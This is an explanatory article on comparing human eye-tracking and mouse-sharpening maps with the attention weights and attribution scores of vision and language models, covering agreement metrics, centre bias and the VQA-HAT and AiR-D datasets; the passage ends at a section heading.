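# Human gaze and eye-tracking data as a standard for model attention and attribution

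## What eye tracking records, what a model's attention records, and how the two are compared

Eye tracking measures where a person looks and for how long. Psychologists have studied eye movements for more than a century, mainly in reading and picture viewing. Since about 2016, computer scientists have also compared eye-tracking recordings with numbers taken from neural networks that do the same task. For example, a person and a network both receive a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What is on the stove?" The eye tracker produces a map of where the person looked, the network produces a score for each part of the photograph, and a statistic measures how closely the two agree. The procedure is the same for text, with words in place of parts of the photograph.

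Some researchers compare human gaze with model attention to learn whether networks process pictures and sentences similarly to people. Others want to evaluate explanations of a model's answers. Developers often display a network's internal scores as a heat map to show users what an answer was based on, and human gaze seems a natural standard for judging these maps. How reliable that standard is depends on what the gaze data and the model's scores each measure, and on how the comparison is calculated.

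### Fixations, saccades and skipped words

When people read a page or look at a picture, their eyes pause on one spot, called a fixation, then jump to another, called a saccade. A fixation typically lasts a fifth to a third of a second. *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision on reading*, a review of reading in people with a "lazy eye", gives an average of 200 to 250 milliseconds for fixations in reading. The eye moves too fast during a saccade to pick up anything useful, so people take in nearly all visual detail during fixations.

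People have to move their eyes because only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, resolves fine detail. It covers about two degrees of visual angle, or roughly eight letters of ordinary print, and vision is coarser further out. According to the review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, readers obtain useful letter information from a window of some 18 to 20 characters, which in English extends only three or four characters to the left of the fixation and much further to the right. A reader can therefore often identify the next word without landing on it. Readers skip about one word in three on the first pass, and *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2* reports that these tend to be short, common and predictable words. Some 10 to 15 per cent of saccades return to earlier text.

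Most eye trackers today film the eye, and software estimates the direction of gaze from the image of the pupil. A second algorithm then divides the gaze positions into fixations and saccades, for instance by classifying a movement as a saccade if its speed exceeds 30 degrees per second and its acceleration and distance also exceed set thresholds. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, point out that changing the settings can alter both the number of fixations and their length. They think the choice of algorithm matters little as long as the minimum fixation is longer than about 60 milliseconds and the minimum saccade is larger than about one degree. They are more cautious about treating gaze as a proxy for attention, which nobody can measure directly.

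### From fixations to a map or a score per word

A list of fixations is hard to compare with a network's scores, so researchers turn it into a human attention map. For an image they place a small Gaussian hill on every fixation and add the hills up:

$$H(x)=\sum_k d_k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-f_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a position in the image, $f_k$ the location of the $k$-th fixation, $d_k$ its duration and $\sigma$ the width of the blur. Setting every $d_k$ to 1 gives a map that counts fixations regardless of duration. Dividing by the total makes the map sum to 1. The map is blurred partly because a person sees an area around the fixated point, and partly because the tracker's error is of similar size. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) follow the common practice of setting $\sigma$ to one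 degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their laboratory.

Their data also show why researchers usually average over people. Each of 39 viewers saw each of 300 photographs for two seconds, long enough for four to six fixations. A map from one viewer is therefore mostly empty, and averaging over many viewers fills the gaps. But *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) kept a separate map for each participant, after weighting fixations by duration and blurring them, to compare a model with individuals. Other researchers make human attention maps without an eye tracker, by recording which parts of a blurred image a person uncovers with a mouse. People move a mouse more slowly and deliberately than they move their eyes.

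For text, software assigns each fixation to a word. When the screen shows a single line, the horizontal position is enough, and the space between two words usually counts as part of the second. Passages of several lines are harder because the recorded gaze can drift vertically onto the wrong line. Reading researchers measure the time spent on a word in several ways. First fixation duration covers only the first fixation. Gaze duration adds any further fixations before the eyes leave the word. Total reading time also includes fixations from later returns and is the usual choice for comparison with networks. The corpus paper *OneStop* lists this as total fixation duration.

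Suppose five people read the sentence "A senator resigned early Monday." Four skip "A" and the fifth looks at it for 200 milliseconds, so its average total reading time is 40 milliseconds. Nobody skips the other four words, which average 310, 350, 190 and 170 milliseconds. In *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022) divide such averages by their sum, which here gives 0.04, 0.29, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.16. The choice to count a skip as zero affects the ranking. If the average for "A" included only the reader who looked at it, it would be 200 milliseconds, higher than the averages for "early" and "Monday".

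### Attention weights

Most of the networks in these comparisons are transformers. A transformer works on tokens: small square patches of an image, or word pieces, which are whole words or fragments of words. The network holds a vector, that is a list of numbers, for each token, and every layer revises these vectors by mixing information between positions. The attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. From each token's vector the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

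$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $o_i$ is the mixture that goes on to the next step. The weights of each position $i$ are positive and sum to 1, which is one reason why they look so much like a map of where someone looked.

A layer carries out this operation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Molmo 7B-D, one of the vision-language models that Christian and colleagues examined, has 28 layers of 28 heads, so it produces 784 maps for every word it generates. Any single map of "the attention of the model" is therefore a summary that depends on which heads researchers select or average. Morger and colleagues average over the heads of the first layer in one analysis and of the last layer in another,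 and get clearly different results. Christian and colleagues average over the generated words and keep only the head that agrees best with human fixations. Among several hundred candidates, some head will fit well by chance, so they choose the head on four fifths of the images and score it on the remaining fifth.

Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of how much a model uses each word. After the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so a large weight on the position of "senator" is not necessarily a large weight on the word itself. Attention flow, a score computed from the maximum flow through the attention weights of all layers, is meant to account for this mixing. In addition, the layer multiplies $A_{ij}$ by $v_j$, so a high weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Researchers have also found quite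 different sets of attention weights that lead to the same prediction.

### Gradient attribution

Attribution starts from the output instead. It asks how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly, and the gradient answers this. In the version that Morger and colleagues use for language models, one word $t_i$ is hidden behind a mask, and the score of input token $j$ is

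$$s_{ij}=\left\lVert \nabla_{x_j} f_{t_i}(X_i)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $X_i$ is the sentence with the mask in place, $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, and $f_{t_i}$ is the network's raw score for the correct word, before conversion into a probability. A large value means that a small change to token $j$ would change that raw score a lot. Masking each word in turn and adding up each token's contributions gives one total per token for the whole sentence. The calculation is similar for images, with pixels or internal image features replacing $x_j$.

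Unlike a single layer's attention weights, the gradient passes through the entire network, including the value vectors. But it only describes the effect of very small changes around the given input, and a network can react differently to a large change such as deleting a word. The formula uses the gradient's length, so it does not distinguish a token that supports the output from one that counts against it.

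### Matching the units

People look at pixels and words, but networks process images as patches and text as word pieces. A typical vision transformer divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. To compare this grid with a gaze map, Christian and colleagues enlarge it to 256 by 256 pixels by smooth interpolation. All 65,536 pixels therefore derive from 196 numbers, or from 64 for one of their models, Qwen3.5 9B, which has an 8 by 8 grid. The pixels are not independent observations, and Christian and colleagues run their significance tests over images and participants instead.

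For text, Morger and colleagues discard the scores of special tokens, which mark the beginning and end of the input and correspond to nothing a reader sees, and add up the scores of the pieces of each word. Suppose a tokenizer splits "resigned" into "resign" and "ed", with scores of 0.19 and 0.08. The word then gets 0.27, and the model's scores for the example sentence are 0.05, 0.30, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.18. Addition is reasonable, but it can produce some of the agreement between the model's scores and reading times. Long and rare words break into more pieces and so tend to get higher sums, and readers also spend the most time on them.

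### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Close agreement between a model's map and a human map does not by itself show how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that researchers often run together: plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users spot errors and would look sensible on correct answers, but they would be unrelated to what the model used. When a judge might rely on a model's forecast that a defendant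 will reoffend, Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation perhaps the worst case.

They conclude that neither human judgement nor human gold labels belong in a test of faithfulness, since both reflect people's ideas of what the model should do. The same argument applies to gaze, even though viewers aren't asked for an opinion, because they know nothing about the model and a record of their eye movements cannot contain information about how it works. Agreement with gaze therefore measures plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, for example by deleting the words with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes.

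A poor match between an attention map and a gaze map is harder to interpret than a good one. The model may rely on different regions than people do, or it may rely on the same regions and its attention weights may not reflect this. The comparison alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Measures of agreement

Rank correlation is the most common measure for text and is frequent with images too. One sorts the items by each of the two scores and compares the positions. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

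$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ the number of items. In the example sentence the readers' order, from most to least, is "resigned", "senator", "early", "Monday", "A". The model has the first two the other way round and the rest in the same order. The squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. That sounds impressive for so little data. Of the 120 possible orders of five words, five would reach 0.90 or more, so a random ordering gets there about 4 per cent of the time. The average has to run over many sentences before it means anything. The earlier decision about skipped words matters as well: with "A" at 200 milliseconds, the correlation would be 0.60.

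Rank correlation depends only on order, so it doesn't measure how sharply a map is concentrated. In two of Christian and colleagues' four captioning models, attention was almost flat, spread over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 patches, while human gaze concentrated on about 18 or 26, depending on the task. The tiny differences within those flat maps matched the order of human gaze, and the two models scored higher than the two with sharper maps. Smoothness also affects the score, since blurring the model's map raised agreement with gaze for every model they trained.

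Normalized scanpath saliency, or NSS, takes account of the size of the scores. One rescales the model's map $P$ to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and then averages its values at the $N$ places where people fixated:

$$\text{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{P(f_k)-\bar P}{s_P}$$

with $\bar P$ the mean and $s_P$ the standard deviation of the map. Zero is chance, and a score of 1 means that fixations fall on places one standard deviation above the map's average. High values in places where nobody looked enlarge the standard deviation and pull the score down. A map that simply peaks in the middle of every image can still do well.

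AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, treats the map as a detector of fixations. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fixated pixel $f$ has a higher value than a randomly chosen other pixel $u$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr[P(f)>P(u)]+\tfrac12\Pr[P(f)=P(u)]$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the values counts, so low values spread over the whole image barely affect the score as long as the fixated places have higher ones. Shuffled AUC uses the same formula but draws $u$ from places that people fixated in other images. Those places are mostly near the middle, so a map that only predicts the middle falls to 0.5. This can overcorrect, because a model that correctly predicts central fixations gets little credit even when the subject of the photograph is in the centre.

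Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions, each of which sums to 1, and is 0 when they are identical. With $P$ for the model, $Q$ for the people and $M=(P+Q)/2$ for their average,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum, 1, when the two distributions have no overlap. The related Kullback–Leibler divergence has no maximum, and grows without limit where the model's map is near zero and the human map is not. Bylinskii and colleagues removed a quarter of the salient pixels from the human map itself and found that the Kullback–Leibler score of this nearly correct map was worse than chance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this unlimited growth by comparing each distribution with their average, $M$. However, a low divergence can make a model look better than it is. For the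 example sentence the value is about 0.004, but a model that gave each of the five words the same score of 0.2, and so did not distinguish between them, would reach about 0.06, which is still very close to zero.

None of these formulas includes distance in the image. Apart from the tolerance that the blur adds, they penalize a peak that just misses the right object as much as an equal peak in the opposite corner.

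### The human ceiling and the pull of the centre

People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a model should not be expected to agree with them more than they do. Researchers therefore calculate a human ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other under the same measure. Christian and colleagues found that the rank correlation between two participants who looked at the same image averaged only 0.25 when they described the scene, and 0.27 when they said what someone in the picture was paying attention to. A correlation of 0.22 in the first task, though weak by ordinary standards, is 89 per cent of the ceiling.

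Different ways of computing the human ceiling give different answers. Researchers can compare pairs of individuals, one individual with the average of the rest, or one half of the group with the other half. Bylinskii and colleagues increased the group size and extrapolated to infinitely many viewers. A ceiling computed from pairs is low because both maps are sparse and noisy, and a smooth map that captures what people have in common can score above it. Percentages of the human ceiling from two studies are comparable only if both computed the ceiling in the same way.

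The other indispensable reference point is centre bias. People tend to look at the middle of an image whatever it shows, partly because photographers put the subject there and partly out of habit in front of a screen. Bylinskii and colleagues scored several simple predictors that contain no analysis of the image:

| Predictor of fixations | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many viewers (extrapolated) | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
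| One other viewer | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A blob in the image centre | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Fixations from a different image | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under AUC, a blob in the centre of the image scores almost as well as a real person who has seen the picture. The same holds in current work. In *DeepGaze3.5-VL*, a study of models that predict gaze, Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer (2026) report an AUC of 0.81 for the centre alone on a standard set of photographs, against 0.90 to 0.92 for three earlier specialised models. They prefer to measure, in bits, how much better a model predicts each fixation than the centre does. Without a centre baseline, an AUC of 0.80 is almost no evidence of whether a model responds to the content of the image.

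### Controlling for simple causes

Readers spend more time on long words and on rare words. Word length and word frequency therefore each predict reading time without any understanding of the sentence, much as the image centre predicts where people look in a picture. Morger and colleagues found that in German textbook passages, length alone correlated with total reading time at 0.85, while the best scores from a language model reached about 0.8.

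The example sentence has the same trouble. Its words are 1, 7, 8, 5 and 6 letters long. Ranked by length, they differ from the readers' order only in that "Monday" and "early" change places, and the correlation is again 0.90. Counting letters does exactly as well as the neural network. The two are not interchangeable, however, for the model's scores correlate with length at 0.80 rather than 1. A partial correlation estimates how far model and readers still agree once one has removed what each shares with length:

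$$\rho_{MR\cdot L}=\frac{\rho_{MR}-\rho_{ML}\,\rho_{RL}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ML}^2)(1-\rho_{RL}^2)}}=\frac{0.90-0.80\times 0.90}{\sqrt{0.36\times 0.19}}\approx 0.69$$

The letters $M$, $R$ and $L$ stand for model, readers and length. Some agreement remains in this small example because readers and model both place "early" above the longer word "Monday".

The same correction applies to images, using a map of average fixations instead of word length. Christian and colleagues applied it to GBVS, an older program that marks the regions of a picture that stand out from the rest. On the description task, GBVS scored 92 per cent of the human ceiling. Its score fell to 21 per cent after they controlled for the centre and recomputed the ceiling in the same way, because most of its success had come from favouring the middle of the picture.

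Correcting for word length or centre bias can also remove too much. Long words take longer to read partly because they contain more to process, and Bylinskii and colleagues note that looking at the centre of an image is part of how people view pictures. There is no reason to discard either predictor when the purpose is to predict gaze, but the agreement that length or centre position can produce alone has to be removed before testing whether a model and a person pick out the same evidence in a particular image or sentence.

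## VQA-HAT: people sharpen a blurred image to answer a question

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. By 2016 the most accurate VQA models included an attention step. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) asked whether this step selects the same image regions that people choose. They needed human attention maps for thousands of questions, and eye tracking is expensive at that scale, so they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed the workers blurred photographs and recorded which parts each worker sharpened with a mouse. Researchers were still using the resulting dataset, VQA-HAT (Human ATtention), to test attribution methods in 2025.

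### Three interfaces and a second group of workers

Workers dragged the mouse over the blurred image as if colouring it in. Each pass made the region it covered a little sharper, so a finished map records how much a worker sharpened each region. The blurred version showed enough of the scene for workers to guess where to start.

Das and colleagues tried three interfaces, which differed in what the worker knew. The first showed only the blurred image and the question, and the worker had to type an answer. Some workers lightly sharpened large areas while searching, and others stopped too early. For example, a worker counting the visible players might find two, answer "2" and never uncover the third. The second interface also showed the correct answer, and the worker had to sharpen the image just enough for someone else to answer the question from it. The third added the original sharp photograph.

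A second group of workers then tried to answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. They were right 75.2 per cent of the time with images from the first interface, 78.7 per cent with the second and 71.2 per cent with the third. With the full original image, people reached 80.0 per cent. The third interface gave workers the most information but produced the least useful maps. Das and colleagues call its task counterintuitive, because a worker who can see everything has to imagine someone who can't. These workers presumably sharpened too little of the image.

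People answered almost as accurately with the second interface as with the full image, but Das and colleagues do not report how often people answer correctly from the blurred image alone. Some questions, such as those about the colour of a large object, need no sharpening, so it is unclear how much of the 78.7 per cent accuracy is due to the regions workers chose.

Using the second interface, about 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 question-image pairs from the VQA training set, a little under a quarter of that set. They also produced maps for 1,374 pairs from the validation set, about 1 per cent of it. Three workers marked each validation pair, which lets researchers measure how well people agree.

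These maps record deliberate mouse strokes, not gaze. The worker already knows the answer, decides what another person would need to see, and is paid per task, which rewards speed. The result resembles a rationale, a region marked on purpose as evidence, more than a record of fixations. It omits most of the searching and checking that an eye tracker would record. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that workers also sometimes sharpen irrelevant regions, which adds noise. The map may also miss evidence that is recognizable even when blurred.

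Later descriptions of the dataset tend to be unclear on this point. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) write that people sharpened regions until they could confidently answer, which fits the first interface better than the second. The later eye-tracking dataset VQA-MHUG helps to test whether mouse maps of this kind match real eye movements.

### Model attention on a 14 by 14 grid

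Das and colleagues compared the validation maps with two models. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN) has two successive attention layers. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt), then the top entry in the public VQA competition, produces separate attention maps from the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. Both models are older than the transformers described above, and both use a convolutional network to convert the image into a grid of feature vectors, then use the question to assign a weight to each cell. Training rewarded only correct answers, so it did not directly push the weights towards regions that a person would choose.

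For comparison, the study included a saliency model by Judd and colleagues, which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. The model does not take the question as input.

They reduced every map to 14 by 14 cells and computed the rank correlation. They used ranks because a single "temperature" setting can make a model's attention more peaked or more even without changing the order of the cells. The right-hand column of the table gives the scores after a check for centre bias.

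| Map compared with the human maps | All validation pairs | After the centre-bias check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | not reported |
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| A blob in the image centre | 0.458 | zero or less by construction |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | -0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

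The best VQA model reached 42 per cent of the human ceiling, while the saliency model, which was not given the question, reached 80 per cent. Das and colleagues concluded that the attention models of the time did not seem to attend to the same regions as people. But a blob in the middle of every image reached 74 per cent of the ceiling, so most of the saliency model's lead could come from favouring the centre. The human maps favour the centre partly because people wrote the VQA questions while looking at the images and tended to ask about prominent things in the middle.

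Das and colleagues also suggested that agreement with people rises slightly with accuracy, since HieCoAtt answered 62.1 per cent of questions correctly and SAN 58.9 per cent. Two models are very little evidence for a trend, and HieCoAtt's word-level map agreed with people less than SAN's map did. Later results are mixed. In *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018) list two models with accuracies of 62.3 and 65.2 per cent that both correlate with the human maps at 0.276, and a third with 66.2 per cent that reaches 0.354. When they trained the first model's attention on boxes around relevant objects, its correlation rose as high as 0.580 while its accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent.

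Rank correlation has a further difficulty with these maps. All cells that a worker never sharpened have the same value, and Das and colleagues broke such ties by adding tiny random numbers and averaging over three runs. Suppose that $t$ of the $n$ cells are tied at the bottom, and that a model puts all the other cells in exactly the worker's order. Its expected score is still only

$$E[\rho]=1-\frac{t(t^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

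For 196 cells, this is 0.875 if the worker left half the image untouched and 0.58 if three quarters. The same effect lowers the agreement between people, so the ceiling of 0.623 probably understates how often workers chose the same regions.

### The check for centre bias

To remove the effect of centre bias, Das and colleagues dropped every human map whose rank correlation with a central blob was positive and recomputed the scores on the rest. The saliency model's score fell from 0.497 to -0.063, and HieCoAtt's whole-question map now scored highest, at 0.114. They concluded that, after discounting centre bias, a VQA model's attention matches human attention better than saliency that ignores the question does.

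This filter discards most of the data. Das and colleagues do not say how many maps remain, but the standard errors grow from 0.004 to between 0.009 and 0.012. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if the scores vary as much as before, about 150 to 270 of the 1,374 pairs remain, or between a ninth and a fifth. The remaining pairs are unusual cases in which the worker mostly sharpened places away from the middle. There is no human ceiling for them, so we can't tell whether 0.114 is far from what people would achieve.

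The filter also reverses the bias instead of removing it. Every remaining map has a zero or negative correlation with the centre. A model map that favours the centre therefore loses, whatever else it gets right, and a map that happens to favour the edges gains. A partial correlation would keep all the pairs and subtract only the agreement that the centre can explain. For the saliency model, the published averages allow a rough estimate, because its maps correlate with the central blob at 0.877 and the human maps at 0.458:

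$$\frac{0.497-0.877\times 0.458}{\sqrt{(1-0.877^2)(1-0.458^2)}}\approx 0.22$$

The figure is only a rough estimate, because a proper calculation would go image by image. It suggests that the saliency model captured something about the human maps beyond their central position, whereas the filtered score of -0.063 suggests that it captured nothing. The same estimate can't be made for the VQA models, because Das and colleagues do not report how central their attention was. HieCoAtt's 0.114 is more than nine standard errors above zero, so its attention does agree somewhat with the human maps on the images left after filtering. It is unknown whether HieCoAtt would also beat the saliency model on ordinary images after a partial correlation.

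### Necessary and sufficient regions

Even a perfect correction for centre bias would leave it unclear what the human maps measure. Das and colleagues distinguish regions that are sufficient for an answer from regions that are necessary. If the question is "What animal is present in the picture?", a region showing the cat is sufficient, and so is every larger region that contains the cat. If the cat covers 20 of the 196 cells, each of the other 176 can be included or left out, which gives $2^{176}$ sufficient regions, or about $10^{53}$.

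A map that is both necessary and sufficient would show the smallest region from which a person can answer correctly. Das and colleagues consider this ill-posed at the level of pixels, because people would probably still recognise a cat with random pixels blacked out. Several small, non-overlapping regions, such as the cat's head and its hindquarters, may also each be enough. They leave open whether the distinction between necessary and sufficient would work better for objects or other meaningful units.

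Workers had to sharpen as little of the image as possible, so each map shows roughly one small region, out of many, that was enough to answer the question. VQA models aren't trained to use as little of the image as possible. A low correlation with these maps can therefore mean that the model used a larger region than the worker did, or a different one that was just as good.

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) gives two examples from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 32B. One question asked what type of court a photograph shows, and the model answered clay. Workers had sharpened the player, while Shen's attribution map highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The orange was presumably visible through the blur, so workers would have had no reason to sharpen it. The other question was whether people in a boat were going forward or backward. Workers sharpened the boat, while the attribution map highlighted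 the oars and the splash. The model answered correctly in both cases, although the attribution maps disagreed with the human ones.

### Later attribution scores on the same maps

Das and colleagues had tested only the VQA models' attention weights. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) applied two attribution methods to the same 1,374 validation pairs, using a VQA model that had no attention step. First, they covered one cell of a 16 by 16 grid at a time with a grey patch and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. These occlusion maps correlated with the human maps at 0.173. They also used guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but blocks negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps correlated at 0.292, higher than any attention map in the original study.

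Grad-CAM, another gradient method from 2016, works with the last convolutional layer of the image network. This layer produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some kind of visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the answer's score $y$ and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

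Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports a correlation of 0.136 for the same kind of VQA model that Goyal and colleagues used. The correlation for this kind of model was therefore 0.136, 0.173 or 0.292, depending on how researchers extracted the map.

Two further results from this period show that an attention map can score high without coming from the process that answers the question. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018) describes a system with one part that answers and another that writes a justification. The answering part's attention correlated with the human maps at 0.223, and the justifying part's at 0.396. In *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017) trained a network only to predict the human maps. It scored 0.668, above the agreement of 0.623 between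 people. This is possible because the figure for people comes from comparing pairs of noisy individual maps.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a correlation of -0.09 for a Grad-CAM-style score. The correlation rose to 0.18 after they trained the model on human maps, a method covered under training below. They ranked boxes around objects instead of grid cells, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others.

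Two 2025 studies of vision-language models reached opposite conclusions. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) searched for a small mask whose pixels make the answer much less probable when blurred and keep it probable when shown alone. The masks for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision correlated with the human maps at -0.201 and -0.195. Xing and colleagues regard a model's focus as a fact about the model that need not match where people focus.

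Shen disputes the result and attributes it to the search, which favours sparse, scattered pixels. Sparse masks explain a small overlap with the human maps but not, by themselves, a negative correlation, since a few marked pixels with the rest ranked at random would score near zero.

Shen tested several attribution methods on Qwen2.5-VL 32B, using open-ended questions with at least three human maps each. Shen also tested the methods' faithfulness. Deletion removes the highest-scoring image patches and measures the model's confidence in its answer, so a lower value is better. Insertion restores the same patches to a blurred image, and a higher value is better. The table shows results for the top 30 per cent of patches.

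| Map | Rank correlation with people | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, averaged over layers | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention multiplied through all layers | -0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Attention weighted by gradients, all layers | -0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| The same, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE, which gives later layers more weight | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
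| Human maps | 1 by definition | 0.589 | 0.502 |

For a single model, the correlation ranges from -0.153 to 0.250 depending on the attribution method, so a low score for one method is weak evidence that the model ignores the regions people choose. The human maps were better than all six attribution methods at locating the patches Qwen2.5-VL needed. Methods that agreed more with people also tended to do better on deletion and insertion. Plausibility and faithfulness therefore largely agreed in this comparison, as one would expect if the model usually relied on the same regions as the workers.

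The masks of Xing and colleagues are a counterexample. They did very well on deletion and insertion, which the search optimises directly, but still disagreed with the human maps. The insertion test also suits the human maps unusually well, since workers made them by sharpening parts of a blurred image. GLIMPSE's correlation of 0.250 depends on settings that Shen selected for the best scores. Without the extra weight on later layers, it drops to -0.167.

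## AiR-D: eye tracking through the steps of a visual question

*AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tracked people's eyes during VQA to study where they look while working out an answer, and whether people who answer wrong have looked in the wrong place. The mouse maps of VQA-HAT cannot show either. The paper describes its dataset, AiR-D (named after "Attention with Reasoning"), as the first eye-tracking dataset for VQA. A longer second paper, *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), also compared gaze on the same image under different questions and tested how much a model's accuracy depends on its attention.

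### Three seconds per image

The questions came from GQA, a VQA dataset of ordinary photographs. Each photograph has a scene graph, which is an annotated list of its objects with their attributes and relations. Software generates the questions by filling in templates from this list. Some of the questions are trivial or ambiguous, so Chen and colleagues kept only images with at least 16 annotated relations and questions whose relevant objects covered no more than 4 per cent of the image. One of them then selected 1,422 questions on 987 images by hand, making sure that each question had a single correct answer.

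Twenty paid participants, 16 men and 4 women aged 18 to 38, wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read the question for as long as they liked, then pressed a button and saw the image for three seconds. The question then reappeared and they answered it. The image spanned 30 degrees of visual angle in both width and height, so the fovea covered less than half a per cent of it at a time. Participants made about ten fixations per image.

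Participants answered 77.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Of the questions, 479 received only correct answers and 934 received both correct and incorrect ones. Where they could, Chen and colleagues made separate fixation maps for the people who answered a question correctly and those who did not. Averaged over all questions, the two groups distributed their gaze over the image in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.997, so a stronger pull towards the centre does not explain the wrong answers.

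### Questions as sequences of operations

One question in GQA is whether there is a bag to the left of the girl wearing jeans. To answer it, one can find the jeans, then the girl wearing them, then look for a bag to her left. GQA stores each question as a small program of such steps, drawn from 127 types of operation. Chen and colleagues reduced these types to eight and used the scene graph to determine which objects are relevant at each step.

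| Operation | Relevant objects | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Select | All objects of a named category | Highest-scoring object |
| Filter | Objects from the previous step that have a given attribute | Highest-scoring object |
| Query, verify | Objects from the previous step whose attribute the question asks for or checks | Highest-scoring object |
| Or | Objects from all the steps it combines | Highest-scoring object |
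| Relate | Objects from the previous step and those of a second category | Mean over the groups |
| Compare, and | Objects from all the steps they combine | Mean over the groups |

Some questions mention an object that is not in the image, as when a question asks about a red bottle and the answer is "no". For these, the relevant objects are those in the scene that most often occur with the missing one, up to a limit of 20.

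The score, AiR-E, is a variant of NSS. Instead of averaging the rescaled attention map $A$ over fixations, it averages the map inside the box $B$ that annotators drew around an object:

$$\text{AiR-E}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\frac{A(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the map, and $|B|$ is the number of pixels in the box. Suppose the question is whether a car and a lamp differ in colour, and the map has 16 cells. The lamp fills one cell of value 8, the car fills four cells of value 2, and the remaining eleven cells are 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the lamp scores $(8-1)/2=3.5$ and the car scores $(2-1)/2=0.5$. The comparison requires both objects, so its score is the mean of the two, 2.0. An "or" step would take the higher score, 3.5.

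Chen and colleagues report scores for a question of this kind. For people who answered correctly, the lamp scored 5.943 and the car 5.293, so the comparison scored their average, 5.618. For people who answered incorrectly, the comparison scored 1.904.

AiR-E does not measure agreement between models and people. It measures how well each of them agrees with the annotated boxes. It also depends on the size of the object. If a box covers a share $p$ of the image, no map can score more than

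$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is 4.9 for a box covering 4 per cent of the image and almost 10 for one covering 1 per cent. Average scores for different operations are therefore hard to compare, since the operations may involve objects of different sizes.

### Right and wrong answers, objects and grids

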